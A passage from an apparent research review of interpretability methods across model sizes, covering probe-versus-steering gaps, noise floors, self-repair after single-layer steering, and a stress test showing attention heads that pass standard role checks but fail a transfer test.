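However, the smallest of these models has 3 billion parameters, so the comparison would miss a separation that develops below that size. The three models come from different generations of Llama, and the most detailed evidence is from the capital-letters task. The order of the stages is also partly a matter of definition, because the researchers treated components before the anchor layer as suppliers and those after it as executors.

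Testing every neuron in the 13B model exactly takes about 20 days per task, so neurons were screened with a faster approximation. The approximation shared 80% of its top 1,000 neurons with the exact method in the 3B model, 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. The neuron results are therefore least certain in the largest model.

Results from other models are mixed. The best steering layer in the three omni-modal models was in the same band of relative depth, as universal stages would predict, but the best probe layer could be at almost any depth. In Qwen3, the routing features for agent memory were active at 0.6B, while the content features had no detectable effect until 4B.

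A family of models trained the same way, ranging from well below 1 billion to above 10 billion parameters, would provide a good test of the stage account. If the account is right, the boundaries between stages should fall at about the same fraction of the depth in every model, and the gap between the best probe layer and the best steering layer should be about the same fraction of the depth too.

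### How much of the gap comes from the method

Some of the gap may exist only because reading is easier than intervening. A probe can detect a faint signal by combining thousands of activation values, but an intervention has to shift a running model's activations in the right direction, by the right amount and in enough places to produce an effect larger than the noise.

In Xun's experiment, steering effects are harder to detect in larger models because the noise floor is eight times as high at 12B as at 160M. The largest steering effect in the study was 0.016 logits, which is four times the noise floor in the smallest model but only half of it in the largest. If steering had the same small effect in every model, the study would detect it only in the small ones, and this would look like a loss of control with scale.

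Steering at one layer can also fail because later layers undo it. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model along a probe's direction at a single layer, then used probes in later layers to follow the change. The change disappeared within a few layers, which may be a case of self-repair. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output. Xun steered only one layer at a time, so the 43 null results could mean either that the model doesn't use the signal or that later layers restored it.

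Researchers can disagree even about where the readable signal is. Jiang and Zhang compared their start-token specialists with the highest-ranked units from four other measures of the same phenomenon. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the four, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical sets). The overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

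Errors in the published models add to the uncertainty. Xun found that a widely copied set of Pythia 2.8B files contained the same weights for different training steps. Anyone who used the affected files to follow the model through training would have tested one snapshot several times.

The most direct test of standard methods for assigning roles is a stress test by Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. It used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families) and five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Researchers commonly accept a head's role after three checks:

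- Removing the head damages the task.
- A probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
- Putting the head's normal output back, in the same prompt, repairs the damage.

Quirke added a fourth test. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add.

Clock-time problems in Qwen2.5 7B show why the extra check matters. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats, and by no more than 0.49 on any other kind of problem. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt recovered 82% of the loss. When Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats. Output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head had carried over something general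 about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

The paper lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three checks but failed the fourth, because the move had almost no effect, pushed the wrong way, or did no better than a control. Quirke also tested two-step problems in Qwen2.5, such as (a + b) × c, by adding a direction that separates addition from subtraction. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts at each of two problem formats, so the true rate is probably below 11% for each.

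These failures don't prove that the heads lack the roles, because the transfer test may fail even when a head carries the computation, at least when the prompt gives a competing instruction. The subtraction prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, and other heads can read it. Quirke checked the test with a function vector, a state already known to carry a task. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for something else. In a small model trained to add and subtract, the transfer worked in one of three training runs, and the other two never formed a strong state to transfer.

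The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. All three models are also about the same size, so the stress test can't show whether heads in larger models transfer better or worse. It does show that a head can pass the usual checks at two sizes without performing the same computation at both.

To find out how much of the gap is an artefact, researchers could first insert a signal known to change the answer, such as a function vector, into every model they compare. If its measured effect shrinks as model size increases, the measurement is losing sensitivity. They could then add prompts for the larger models until the noise floors match, before comparing the mechanisms they want to study.
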